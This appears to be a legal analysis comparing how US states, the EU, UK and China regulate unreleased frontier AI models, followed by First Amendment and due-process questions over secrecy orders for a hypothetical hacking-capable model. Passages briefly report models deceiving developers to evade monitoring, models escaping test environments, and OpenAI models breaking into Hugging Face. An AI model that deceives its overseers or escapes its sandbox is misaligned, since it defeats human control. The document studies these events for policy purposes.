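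All three laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computational operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. They classify a developer as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, and most of the duties below apply only to large developers. A laboratory with billions in investment but nothing to sell is therefore not large, although it is especially likely to keep its best model to itself.

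Some duties depend on deployment. The enacted text of the California law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving someone access mainly to develop or evaluate the model does not count, so access for government testers would not be deployment. Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview to find flaws in their own software, so their access probably was deployment, even though the public never got the model.

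Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model that states the model's intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators.

### What a state learns about internal use

A model that never leaves the company needs no transparency report, but a large developer must still publish a safety framework that covers it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer secures unreleased weights, reviews its safeguards before using a model extensively in-house, and handles the risk that a model will evade oversight. Illinois will not require this framework until 2028.

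A developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. California's summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services, New York's to a new office in the Department of Financial Services called DIGIT, and Illinois's to the state emergency management agency. A developer in California can choose another reasonable schedule on its own. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires DIGIT's agreement for a different schedule, and Illinois has a similar rule.

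In variant A, where the company and the federal government both want secrecy, state officials might therefore learn of the danger while the public does not. How much they would learn is uncertain, because none of the three laws lists what a summary must contain. A company could describe the risks of its internal models as a group, without naming them or saying how many there are. The duty also covers only assessments the company has made, so a developer that avoided testing its models would have nothing to summarise, though it would probably be breaking its own framework.

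The test-case company could also argue about the definition of catastrophic risk, which is the same as in SB 53's whistleblower rules. The definition covers "storage" of a model, so switching the model off does not take it outside the law. But the definition may not cover attacks that people launch with the model's help, so the company might conclude that it had no catastrophic risk to report.

### Incidents and deadlines

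All three laws require frontier developers, large or not, to report a critical safety incident. There are four kinds:

- someone gains access to the weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and not in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

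California gives the developer 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York and Illinois give it 72 hours after it learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

These definitions leave out some alarming events. When two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, no injuries or billion-dollar losses came to light, so SB 53 would have required OpenAI to report the attack only if the models had deceived the company in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. If a foreign spy copied the test-case weights, the company would not have to report the theft until somebody was hurt. SB 53's whistleblower chapter uses a wider definition that includes theft leading to property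 damage.

### Confidentiality and audits

A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. These rules would let the test-case company leave out anything it learned from a classified federal report.

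The states exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from public records requests. New York's exemption for the summaries mistakenly refers to section 1421 of the Act instead of section 1422, which contains the duty to send them. A court would probably read the exemption as the legislature intended. The agencies may pass what they receive to other public bodies. In California these include the legislature and the federal government, though officials must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security before sending anything.

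A water company that had heard rumours of the test-case model could not get the summaries. It could report a suspected incident, because all three states accept reports from the public. It could also read the agencies' annual reports, which combine incidents without naming developers.

Illinois goes further than the other two states. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that it is the first state to require developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The requirement starts in 2028 under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and its fee may not depend on the result. The developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published, but can insist that the auditor read them on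 the developer's premises and take no notes.

The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The state also gets a redacted copy, so a private auditor may learn more about an unreleased model than the officials who enforce the law. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed its own framework and the Act, but does not decide whether a model is safe enough to use.

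### Whether a state can stop a model

None of the three laws gives an official the power to halt a model because it is dangerous. New York came closest. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden large developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended Act dropped that rule.

New York and Illinois forbid large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement gives only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. It does not mention any model, and neither law lets officials refuse it because of what a model can do, so the requirement does not work as a licence. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day after a hearing. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that a state spokesperson would not explain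 how New York would act against companies that stay unregistered.

The larger penalties apply to false statements, missing reports and breaches of the developer's own framework. California can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the state attorney general can sue for these penalties.

An attorney general might seek an injunction under a more general law. California's unfair competition statute lets the attorney general ask a court to stop unlawful business practices, and New York has a similar law against persistent illegality in business. Suppose the test-case company promises in its framework not to use a model extensively until certain safeguards work, and then breaks the promise. SB 53 makes the breach unlawful, so California could ask a judge to enforce the promise. The company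 would reply that the legislature chose a fine as the remedy, and expressly provided for injunctions in SB 53's whistleblower chapter but not for a breach like this one. The state has a reasonable argument because SB 53 leaves duties under other laws in place. But the argument works only against a developer that has promised enough in its framework, and no court appears to have ruled on it.

New York's Act also applies only to models that are "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. The Act would not apply if the test-case company ran its model in Virginia for staff in Virginia, but if engineers in Manhattan used the model every day, New York could argue that the model was operating in part in the state.

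### Federal attempts to displace these laws

The Trump administration wants one national policy instead of separate state laws. The 2025 budget bill at first contained a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, according to Zhang and Henderson, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025, a week before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, Trump signed an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court, and other officials to consider withholding some federal broadband money from states with burdensome rules.

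An executive order cannot cancel a state law. To override one, officials need an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling that the state law conflicts with the Constitution or existing federal law. Congress is considering bills that would displace state law but has not passed one. SB 53 does not apply where federal law displaces it or where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. A company that trains a model for the Pentagon could therefore avoid some of the law's duties through the terms of its contract.

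The states are still preparing to enforce their laws. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York has opened its registration portal and set quarterly deadlines for internal-use summaries, and that its attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November.

### The European Union: when a model reaches the market

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies to a general-purpose model when its provider places it on the EU market, wherever that provider is based. A provider does this when it first supplies the model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. Supplying a few customers can be enough, so if any of the organisations that received Mythos Preview were in the EU, Anthropic probably placed it on the market there without releasing it to the public.

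The Act imposes stricter duties on providers of models with systemic risk, meaning models whose capabilities could cause serious harm across the Union. It presumes that a model poses this risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. The provider must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents without undue delay.

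The Act has two exemptions for research. One covers models developed and used solely for scientific research and development. The test-case model would lose this exemption if staff also used it to write the company's ordinary software. The other covers research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except testing in real-world conditions. This second exemption would protect many experimental versions.

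### A model used only inside a US company

Whether the Act covers a model that a US company uses only internally depends largely on recital 97, one of the explanatory statements that precede the Act's binding articles. According to the recital, the duties for models should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. But models with systemic risk should "always be subject to the relevant obligations" because of the harm they could do.

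Someone who wants the Act to cover the test-case model could rely on that last sentence. The binding text also gives a little support, because Article 55 requires providers to deal with systemic risks that stem from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. A model that escaped from a server in Virginia could attack a power station in Poland even if nobody in Europe had bought it. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, internal use also counts as placing a model on the market if the use is essential to a product or service for third parties. A developer that could not run its European service without a secret model might therefore come under the Act.

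The company would start from Article 2, which covers model providers only if they place a model on the Union market. The Act also covers "putting into service", which includes a company's own use, but only for AI systems rather than models, and only for use in the Union. The company could add that a recital cannot create a duty that the articles leave out, since the EU's Court of Justice held in *Nilsson* (1998) that a preamble has no binding legal force. On this reading, "always" means only that a provider already covered by the Act cannot use the internal-process exception for a model with systemic risk.

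The company has the better argument if its staff, servers and uses are all in the United States and its European products do not depend on the model. Anthropic's Model 2 would be a closer case, because some of the code and data staff produced with it may have gone into products sold in Europe. But a model that speeds up such work is not necessarily essential to the product, and the Act does not define how much dependence is enough. If the company gave engineers in Paris access, it would at least have to consider whether it had put an AI system into service in the Union.

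### The Code of Practice and the Commission's powers

The Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but providers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which is for models with systemic risk.

Under that chapter, a company writes a safety framework and gives it to the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models. It must assess four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It also gives the office a report on each model by the time it places the model on the market, with a short extension in some cases. The deadline for a first incident report depends on the harm:

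- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights;
- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

Unlike the American state laws, the Code counts the theft of a model's weights as an incident even if nobody is hurt. Signatories also promise to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they find its risks acceptable. For a model covered by the Act, that promise applies well before release.

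Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules. It can demand documents and test a model through an access point or its source code. It can also require the provider to reduce risks, restrict supply of the model, or withdraw or recall the model. The Act describes these measures as requests, but a provider that ignores one faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission does not appear to have required a provider to withdraw a frontier model so far.

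These powers are suited to products sold in Europe. If the test-case company offered its model there, the Commission could have it withdrawn from the European market, but the company could still run it in Virginia. A provider has more formal protections than OpenAI had when Washington asked it to delay GPT-5.6. The Commission must give reasons when it demands access and hear the provider before fining it, and the Court of Justice can cancel or reduce the fine. Officials must also protect trade secrets and source code.

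### The United Kingdom: strong powers over transactions

British law does not require a developer to report a model or get it approved before release. The AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, is part of a ministry and has no statute of its own. It cannot demand access or delay a launch, so it tests models that developers agree to share and models that anyone can download. According to Ding and Anderson, Moonshot's Kimi K3 broke out of one of the institute's test environments, though it did not try to breach other companies' websites. In its 2024 manifesto, the governing Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but Parliament has not passed any.

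If a British company had built the test-case model and kept it on servers in Manchester, officials would have three main powers, each depending on something the company does.

If the company applied for a UK patent and disclosure might harm national security or public safety, the head of the patent office could issue a secrecy direction under section 22 of the Patents Act 1977. The direction can forbid the company to publish the invention or share information about it with particular people. A minister must review the direction within nine months of the filing date and at least once a year afterwards. Breaching it is punishable by up to two years in prison. The minister can choose to compensate an applicant who suffers hardship. A UK resident with an invention that raises these risks also needs permission to file abroad, unless they filed in the UK at least six weeks earlier. As in the United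 States, these rules do not apply to a company that never applies for a patent.

If somebody acquired the company or the weights, ministers could call in the deal for review under the National Security and Investment Act 2021. The Act covers information with economic value, such as trade secrets, algorithms and software, and a licence to use it can count as an acquisition. In 2022 the government used the Act to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a company in Beijing. Ministers could block a licence for the test-case weights or attach conditions to it. They can act up to five years after a deal but normally have six months once they learn of it. A company that breaks an order can be fined up to 5% of its worldwide turnover or £10 million, whichever is higher. Companies generally have 28 days to challenge a decision in court.

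Sending the weights abroad from Britain could require an export licence under rules made under the Export Control Act 2002. The British control list has no specific entry for model weights, so officials would need to show that the file contained listed technology or that an end-use rule applied. End-use rules cover weapons of mass destruction and some military uses. Unlike the United States, Britain generally does not treat sharing technology with a foreign colleague within the country as an export. The 2002 Act also limits controls on making information public, so the government would have to show that a ban on publishing the weights was necessary.

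None of these powers would stop the Manchester company from running its model. The closest power is in the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets ministers make temporary regulations in an emergency that threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or security. The regulations can allow property to be requisitioned, confiscated or destroyed, with or without compensation. Parliament must approve them within seven days, and they lapse after 30. No government appears to have used this part of the Act, and using it would be hard to justify for a model still under the company's control.

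### China: secrecy, approval and a proposed export ban

Since August 2023, China has required companies that offer a generative AI service to the public in mainland China to follow content and safety rules. If the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the company must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. The rules exclude companies and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there. A Chinese developer could therefore keep the test-case model in-house without the security assessment.

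China's Law on Guarding State Secrets, revised in 2024, covers scientific and technological matters that affect national security. Officials must still formally classify the information, but the law does not require, as American law does, that the government own, produce or control it. Privately owned model weights could therefore become a state secret without a government contract. The highest classification normally lasts up to 30 years. Giving state secrets to a foreigner can lead to life imprisonment in serious cases.

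China has separate rules on information about software flaws, which matter for a model like Mythos Preview. Since 2021, suppliers of network products have had to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days. People who look for such flaws may not share unpublished ones with any foreign organisation except the product's maker. Anthropic shared a list of unpatched flaws with its partners. A Chinese developer could tell Apple about a flaw in Apple's software but could not share such a list with a foreign group of defenders.

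China's Export Control Law of 2020 covers goods, technology and services. It treats a Chinese company's transfer of a controlled item to a foreign person as an export, much like the American rule on deemed exports. Officials can add an item to the control list, impose temporary controls on an unlisted one for up to two years, or tell an exporter that a particular transaction endangers national security. If they refuse a licence, the exporter can ask for an administrative review, but the result is final and the exporter cannot appeal it in court.

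In October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce proposed further restrictions. Ding and Anderson report that the draft would ban exports of AI tools that can attack critical national infrastructure or government networks, or threaten military targets. It could also restrict the overseas deployment of large language models that officials consider "world-leading". The ministry had not adopted the draft when they wrote in November, and does not appear to have done so since.

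The part about "world-leading" models applies whether or not a model is dangerous. The test-case model would probably fall under the ban on attack tools, but a model that only excelled at mathematics might also face restrictions because China wanted to keep an advantage. Charles Li, an analyst at the security company TeamT5, told Ding and Anderson that the Chinese government increasingly sees the hacking skills of Chinese models as "strategic assets". Developers would also find it hard to predict whether the term will cover their model. They can calculate the number of training operations before training starts, but whether the model leads the world depends on what competitors release that month. A model might also lose the label if an American company released a better one.

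For open-weight developers, an export ban would in practice ban publication, because anyone in the world can download published weights. Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model. Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive hacking skills of new models before releasing them. Ding and Anderson link these choices to the government's signals, though commercial reasons and fear of misuse may also have contributed. Researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries.

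The draft, as Ding and Anderson describe it, concerns exports and would not stop a company from using a model within China. But Chinese security agencies could demand the test-case weights under two other laws. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires organisations to cooperate when these agencies collect data for national security, and the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires them to assist intelligence work. A developer would have little prospect of resisting such a demand in court.

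| Place | What triggers the law | What the developer reports | Power to restrict the model | Protection for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Training above 10^26 operations; further duties on deployment | Internal-use summaries; incidents in 15 days | No express power; fines up to $1 million | Redactions; public-records exemption |
| New York (from 2027) | As in California, with a link to the state | The same summaries; incidents in 72 hours; disclosure statement | No express power; fines up to $3 million | As in California |
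| Illinois (from 2027) | As in California | As in New York, plus audits from 2028 | No express power; fines up to $3 million | As in California; limits on auditors' copying |
| European Union | Placing a model on the Union market | Notice above 10^25 operations; risk and incident reports | Restriction, withdrawal or recall from the market | Reasons, hearing, court review |
| United Kingdom | A patent application, acquisition or export | No general duty for models | Secrecy direction, blocked deal or licence refusal | Court review; discretionary patent compensation |
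| China | A public service, classification or export | Security assessment for some public services; software flaws in two days | Refusal of a service, secrecy or export ban | Administrative review of licence refusals, with no appeal to a court |

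## Whether forced secrecy violates freedom of speech

In variant B, the test-case company wants to release its model and the government objects. If officials ordered the company to keep the model secret, it would probably invoke the First Amendment, which forbids the government to abridge the freedom of speech. Its argument would have three premises:

1. What it wants to release is speech.
2. An order against the release is a prior restraint, meaning an order that forbids speech before it takes place.
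3. The government cannot justify such an order.

These premises are much easier to defend for a research paper than for a model's weights. No court appears to have applied them to an order withholding a model. According to the news site SAN, even the suit over the June 2026 export order included no First Amendment argument. The First Amendment limits only the government, so it did not apply to OpenAI's own decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra.

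### How courts came to treat code as speech

In the early 1990s, US export rules treated strong encryption as a weapon. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle. According to SAN, he would have had to register as an arms dealer and get a licence to publish it online. He sued, and in 1996 a federal judge ruled that source code is speech. Three years later a Ninth Circuit panel held, two to one, that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. The panel reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain their ideas to each other. Rozenshtein (2024) points out in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that the panel expressly left open whether machine-readable object code is speech too.

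The Ninth Circuit withdrew that opinion within months so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government then loosened the rules, the rehearing never finished, and a judge dismissed the case in 2003. Lawyers still cite the opinion for its reasoning, but no court has to follow it.

Two rulings from other appeals courts still stand. One is *Junger v. Daley* (2000), in which an Ohio law professor wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it.

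*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) arose after the hacker magazine *2600* posted online a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. The Second Circuit agreed that code can be speech, but it upheld an order against posting the program because the order targeted the program's ability to unlock films, not any idea the program conveyed. Mark and Scher list later cases that the government won on similar grounds, including the prosecution of an engineer for exporting nuclear simulation software.

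### Whether weights express anything

Rozenshtein argues that weights are unlike source code because they function mainly as instructions to a machine. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that humans neither write weights nor can read them. Leading experts needed months and a great deal of computing power to begin interpreting one medium-sized model. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, also conclude that weights should not receive First Amendment protection.

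Mark and Scher reach the same result by comparing weights to object code. They misread *Bernstein* as denying protection to object code, a question the Ninth Circuit left open. The Second Circuit was more protective in *Corley*, where it thought a novel written entirely in object code would still be speech.

Model weights could still be protected speech even though nobody reads them. The First Amendment protects a music recording, and nobody reads the numbers in a music file either. But a music player reproduces something a person composed and performed, whereas weights produce new text that nobody at the company chose or has seen.

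Those who favour protection look for human expression at an earlier stage. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues that a developer makes expressive choices when it selects training data, decides how the model should behave and designs its safeguards. He relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated social media companies' selection of users' posts as editorial judgement. Paradis (2024) perhaps goes furthest, arguing that large language models are models of "pure speech" and that courts should therefore apply strict scrutiny, a test the government usually fails.

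Their argument would be convincing if officials blocked a model because of the political opinions in its output. A developer that trains a model to be blunt or neutral about politics has made a choice about that output. The test-case order instead targets the model's ability to break into a waterworks. The company expresses no opinion by supplying software with that ability, and officials would object to the ability whatever the model's personality. A court could therefore uphold the order without deciding that weights are never speech.

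### Papers, danger reports and paid services

A research paper is speech, and if a court follows *Junger*, so is the training code printed in it. The weaker protection for commercial speech applies mainly to advertising, and a paper that explains a training method is not an advertisement just because a company paid for the work. Mark and Scher's suggestion that research in a commercial setting may receive less protection therefore seems doubtful.

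The First Amendment strongly protects a report's finding that a model is dangerous, because the finding is a statement about public safety. Working attacks in the report's appendix are more like the DVD program in *Corley*. An order could require the company to remove the appendix but still let it publish the finding.

A paid service supplies only answers, and the first federal court to consider whether a chatbot's answers are speech did not decide the question. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida mother sued a chatbot company after her teenage son killed himself. According to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*, the judge accepted in May 2025 that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech. But *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* (Lyons, 2026) reports that she was "not prepared" to hold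 at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, and that the case settled without a ruling on the question.

A 2026 case also leaves the question open. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged a Minnesota law against AI tools that undress people in pictures. Techdirt's *Judge* (2026) reports that the court refused to block the law temporarily because xAI had waited until shortly before the law took effect, and that by September the court had not ruled on the free speech arguments. A developer that wants a judge to suspend a secrecy order should therefore sue at once.

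Scholars disagree about whether courts should extend free-speech protection to a model's output. *Intentionally Unintentional* (Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison, 2025) argues that a model has no intentions, so its output is not speech and users have no right to receive it. Barthold replies that Americans have a right to encounter ideas whatever their source. He has some support from *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), in which the Supreme Court protected people's right to receive communist propaganda from abroad. The digital rights group EFF warns that if output had no protection, the government could ban chatbots that criticise the administration.

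Salib takes a middle position. He thinks that AI output has no protected speaker behind it, but that the First Amendment still gives some protection to tools people use for speaking and listening, such as loudspeakers. This view seems the most workable. It would let a court strike down a ban on chatbots that voice criticism but still treat the test-case model's hacking as a use of software, because nobody is listening when a model breaks into a pump controller by itself.

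### When an order is a prior restraint

American courts are more suspicious of orders that stop publication than of penalties imposed afterwards. *Near v. Minnesota* (1931) concerned a state law that let judges close "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspapers. A judge had used it to shut down a Minneapolis weekly that accused officials of protecting gangsters. The Supreme Court struck down the law by five votes to four. Officials could sue the paper for libel after it published, but they could not stop it from publishing. The Court mentioned a few exceptions, such as stopping a newspaper from publishing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime.

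In the Pentagon Papers case, *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the government cited national security as grounds for prior restraint on the publication of a secret history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court ruled for the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* by six votes to three. The documents' classification was not enough to justify an injunction.

All nine justices wrote separate opinions, so the case produced no agreed test. The standard that Mark and Scher use, "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage, comes from Justice Potter Stewart's opinion, which only one other justice joined. A future court could choose a standard that is somewhat easier for the government to meet, though the burden would still be heavy.

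A licensing system can also be a prior restraint. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the state required cinema owners to submit films to a board of censors before showing them. The Supreme Court held that such a system must include three safeguards:

- The censor must go to court to stop a film and must prove that the law does not protect it.
- Any restraint before the court rules must be brief.
- The court must decide promptly.

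Other cases require clear standards, so that officials cannot refuse a licence because they dislike the speaker. The rules are less strict when a permit does not depend on the content of the speech. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court did not require all the *Freedman* safeguards for permits to hold large events in a park, though officials still needed adequate standards.

The June 2026 letter to Anthropic would fail *Freedman* if that case applied. The letter took effect immediately, cited no published threshold for dangerous models, set no end date and did not require officials to go to court. The withdrawn *Bernstein* opinion criticised the old encryption rules for similar defects. Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* warns that officials with open-ended powers like these could punish a company whose model they consider "too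 woke". Vagle recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system for weights. His advice is sensible because deadlines and court review would burden the government little, and without them a court could strike down the whole system.

### Publishing information or supplying a tool

*Near* and the Pentagon Papers case were about information that affects the world only after people read it. Someone who reads a paper on a training method must understand it, decide to misuse it and do a great deal of work before causing harm, but someone who downloads the test-case weights can tell the model to carry out an attack without understanding how the attack works.

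The Second Circuit relied on a similar distinction in *CFTC v. Vartuli* (2000). A company sold currency traders software that gave buy and sell signals, and it urged them to follow the signals mechanically. The court held that the First Amendment did not protect the signals in that use, because they worked like commands to a machine and conveyed no ideas for customers to consider. The company therefore had to register with the regulator. By the same reasoning, an order against supplying an automated hacking tool would probably not be a classic prior restraint.

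Mark and Scher accept that this distinction is harder to make for language models, which do almost everything by producing text. They also discuss the objection that compulsory safety tests could indirectly censor models. In one experiment, researchers trained models to write insecure computer code, and the models also gave more malicious answers in conversations unrelated to code. If training can have such wide side effects, requiring developers to remove one dangerous skill might also change a model's answers about politics. This is a good reason to be cautious about compulsory retraining, but a temporary ban on release does not change the model.

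### The test the government would have to pass

The outcome would depend heavily on the test that the court chose.

| Test | When a court might use it | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Stewart's test in the Pentagon Papers case | An order stops someone from publishing information | Publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage |
| Strict scrutiny | A law restricts speech because of its content | The law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it |
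| Intermediate scrutiny | A law burdens speech for reasons unrelated to content | The law serves an important interest and does not burden substantially more speech than necessary |
| Rational basis | No speech is involved | The law has a legitimate aim and is a reasonable way to pursue it |

*TikTok v. Garland* (2025) shows how a court might choose intermediate scrutiny without deciding whether weights are speech. Congress had passed a law that would ban TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese parent company sold it. The Supreme Court assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied. It used intermediate scrutiny because the government's concern about Chinese access to the data of 170 million American users was unrelated to what those users said. The Court upheld the law, giving considerable weight to the government's predictions about national security.

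Officials in variant B would argue that hacking ability is likewise unrelated to any message. But an American developer that received a letter from an agency could distinguish its case from TikTok's. TikTok had a foreign parent, the law let the app continue under a new owner, and Congress had passed that law specifically to address the problem after studying it. The Court also stressed that its ruling was narrow.

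TechFreedom's *AI Outputs Are Protected by the First Amendment*, which announces Barthold's paper, argues that most current proposals for AI regulation restrict content and would fail strict scrutiny. Its examples are bans on AI companions for minors and on expert advice from AI. Such bans concern conversation much more than a control on hacking tools does.

Mark and Scher think the government could sometimes pass even strict scrutiny. They cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful ways of resolving disputes. The government did not have to prove that the training would lead to a particular attack. But the Court stressed that people remained free to speak independently about those groups. A developer that publishes a paper for everyone is closer to an independent speaker than to a terrorist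 group's trainer, so *Holder* supports a ban on supplying a model to known attackers better than it supports a ban on publishing a paper.

Mark and Scher expect a licensing system for model releases to survive a First Amendment challenge, but they expect research secrecy to have much more trouble. Mark (2025) presents *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* as only a starting point. Its main conclusion seems right, and it depends more on the difference between a tool and an explanation than on the claim that weights are not speech.

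### Evidence, narrower means and time

If speech is involved, the government would need good evidence of the danger, and a general warning that the model is very capable would not be enough. In the test case the government has some evidence, because the company and government testers both obtained working attacks. A judge would still want to know which control systems are vulnerable, how many are connected to the internet and whether a model that anyone can download can already do the same.

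The government must also consider narrower measures. It could let the company release the model after removing its ability to hack, or give waterworks early access so they could repair their controllers. Strict scrutiny would require officials to explain why these measures would not work. Intermediate scrutiny is less demanding, but a total ban would still be hard to defend if officials had considered nothing else. Officials would also look less credible if they blocked this model while exempting equally dangerous open models from review, as the unpublished federal framework reportedly does.

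An order to wait 30 days while operators repair their systems is much easier to justify than one with no end date. The justification may also expire once competitors match the model. But even a short order can be unlawful. The government lost the Pentagon Papers case although the restraint had lasted only about two weeks.

### Variant B, tried four times

Suppose Congress has clearly authorised each of the following orders. Without a statute, the company could win because the government lacked authority to issue the order, and the court might never decide the First Amendment question.

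**Release of the weights.** A court would probably assume that the First Amendment applies and use intermediate scrutiny, as in *TikTok*. The government's case is strongest here because nobody can recall published weights, users can remove the safeguards, and the company remains free to describe the model in public. An order that expired after a few months unless officials renewed it with fresh evidence would probably survive. A permanent ban might not, especially once an equivalent model was available.

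If the company offered the model as a paid service, customers would use it to write essays and ask questions as well as to find software flaws, so a complete ban would stop much harmless communication. The company could also block dangerous requests, watch for misuse and withdraw the service if something went wrong. To justify a complete ban, officials would need to show that these safeguards fail. The dispute over the Fable 5 jailbreak would then be central, because a minor bypass might justify a repair but not a shutdown. The government could much more easily defend an order limited to the hacking functions.

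An order blocking publication of a paper on the training method would be a classic prior restraint, and the government would probably lose. Building a dangerous model from the paper would probably take months, so the harm would be neither certain nor immediate. The government's best precedent is the 1979 injunction against *The Progressive*, a preliminary ruling about the hydrogen bomb. Current export rules would not support the order, because they exclude technology that its owner publishes or submits to a journal for publication. The *Harvard Law Review* describes a related exclusion for published software as an expression of First Amendment values. The government might have a stronger case for blocking an appendix that contained a working attack on a named controller.

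The company has its strongest free-speech case when it wants to say only that the model exists. "We have a model that can attack power stations" contains no instructions, and voters and power companies have good reason to want to know. Officials could say that the announcement would attract spies, but the company could reduce that risk with better security. The First Amendment also protects a developer's criticism of the government. A federal judge confirmed this when she ruled that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic, according to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*.

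The company would have less freedom to reveal what it had learned from the government. In *Twitter v. Garland* (2023), the Ninth Circuit let officials stop Twitter from publishing the exact number of national security demands it had received. Twitter knew that number only because the government had sent it the demands. The test-case company built its model and discovered the danger itself, so it could announce both. But it might have to keep secret a classified briefing on who was trying to steal the weights.

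## Notice, hearing and judicial review

In variant B, an order against release could pass the free speech tests and still be unlawful because of how officials made it. The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to deprive a person, including a company, of life, liberty or property without due process of law. Procedural due process usually requires officials to tell the company what they plan to do and why, and to consider its answer before they decide.

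### Who can complain

A federal court hears a case only if the plaintiff has standing, meaning a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a ruling could remedy. A developer that receives an order plainly has standing.

Customers may have standing too, since losing a service costs them money. Legion LegalTech sued over the June 2026 export order on that basis. But they have a weak claim to a hearing of their own. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), residents of a nursing home wanted a hearing before officials cut off the home's public funding, which would have forced many of them to move. The Supreme Court held that they had no right to one because officials had acted against the home and harmed the residents only indirectly. By the same reasoning, officials who restrict a model may have to hear its developer but not everyone who uses it.

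An employee has a better claim if officials act against her personally. In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), an engineer at a private defence company lost his security clearance, and then his job, because of statements by informants he never met. The Court ruled for him because neither Congress nor the president had authorised such a procedure. The test-case company's foreign staff have due process rights while in the United States. But an export control letter would go to their employer, and it is uncertain whether they could demand their own hearing.

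Outsiders who fear the model have the weakest legal position. If the AI company and the government agree on secrecy, as in variant A, a water company would need to show more than a general risk of attack to have standing to sue. The Supreme Court held in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013) that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending". The water company also could not usually force officials to restrict the model, because under *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), courts presume that they cannot review an agency's decision not to act.

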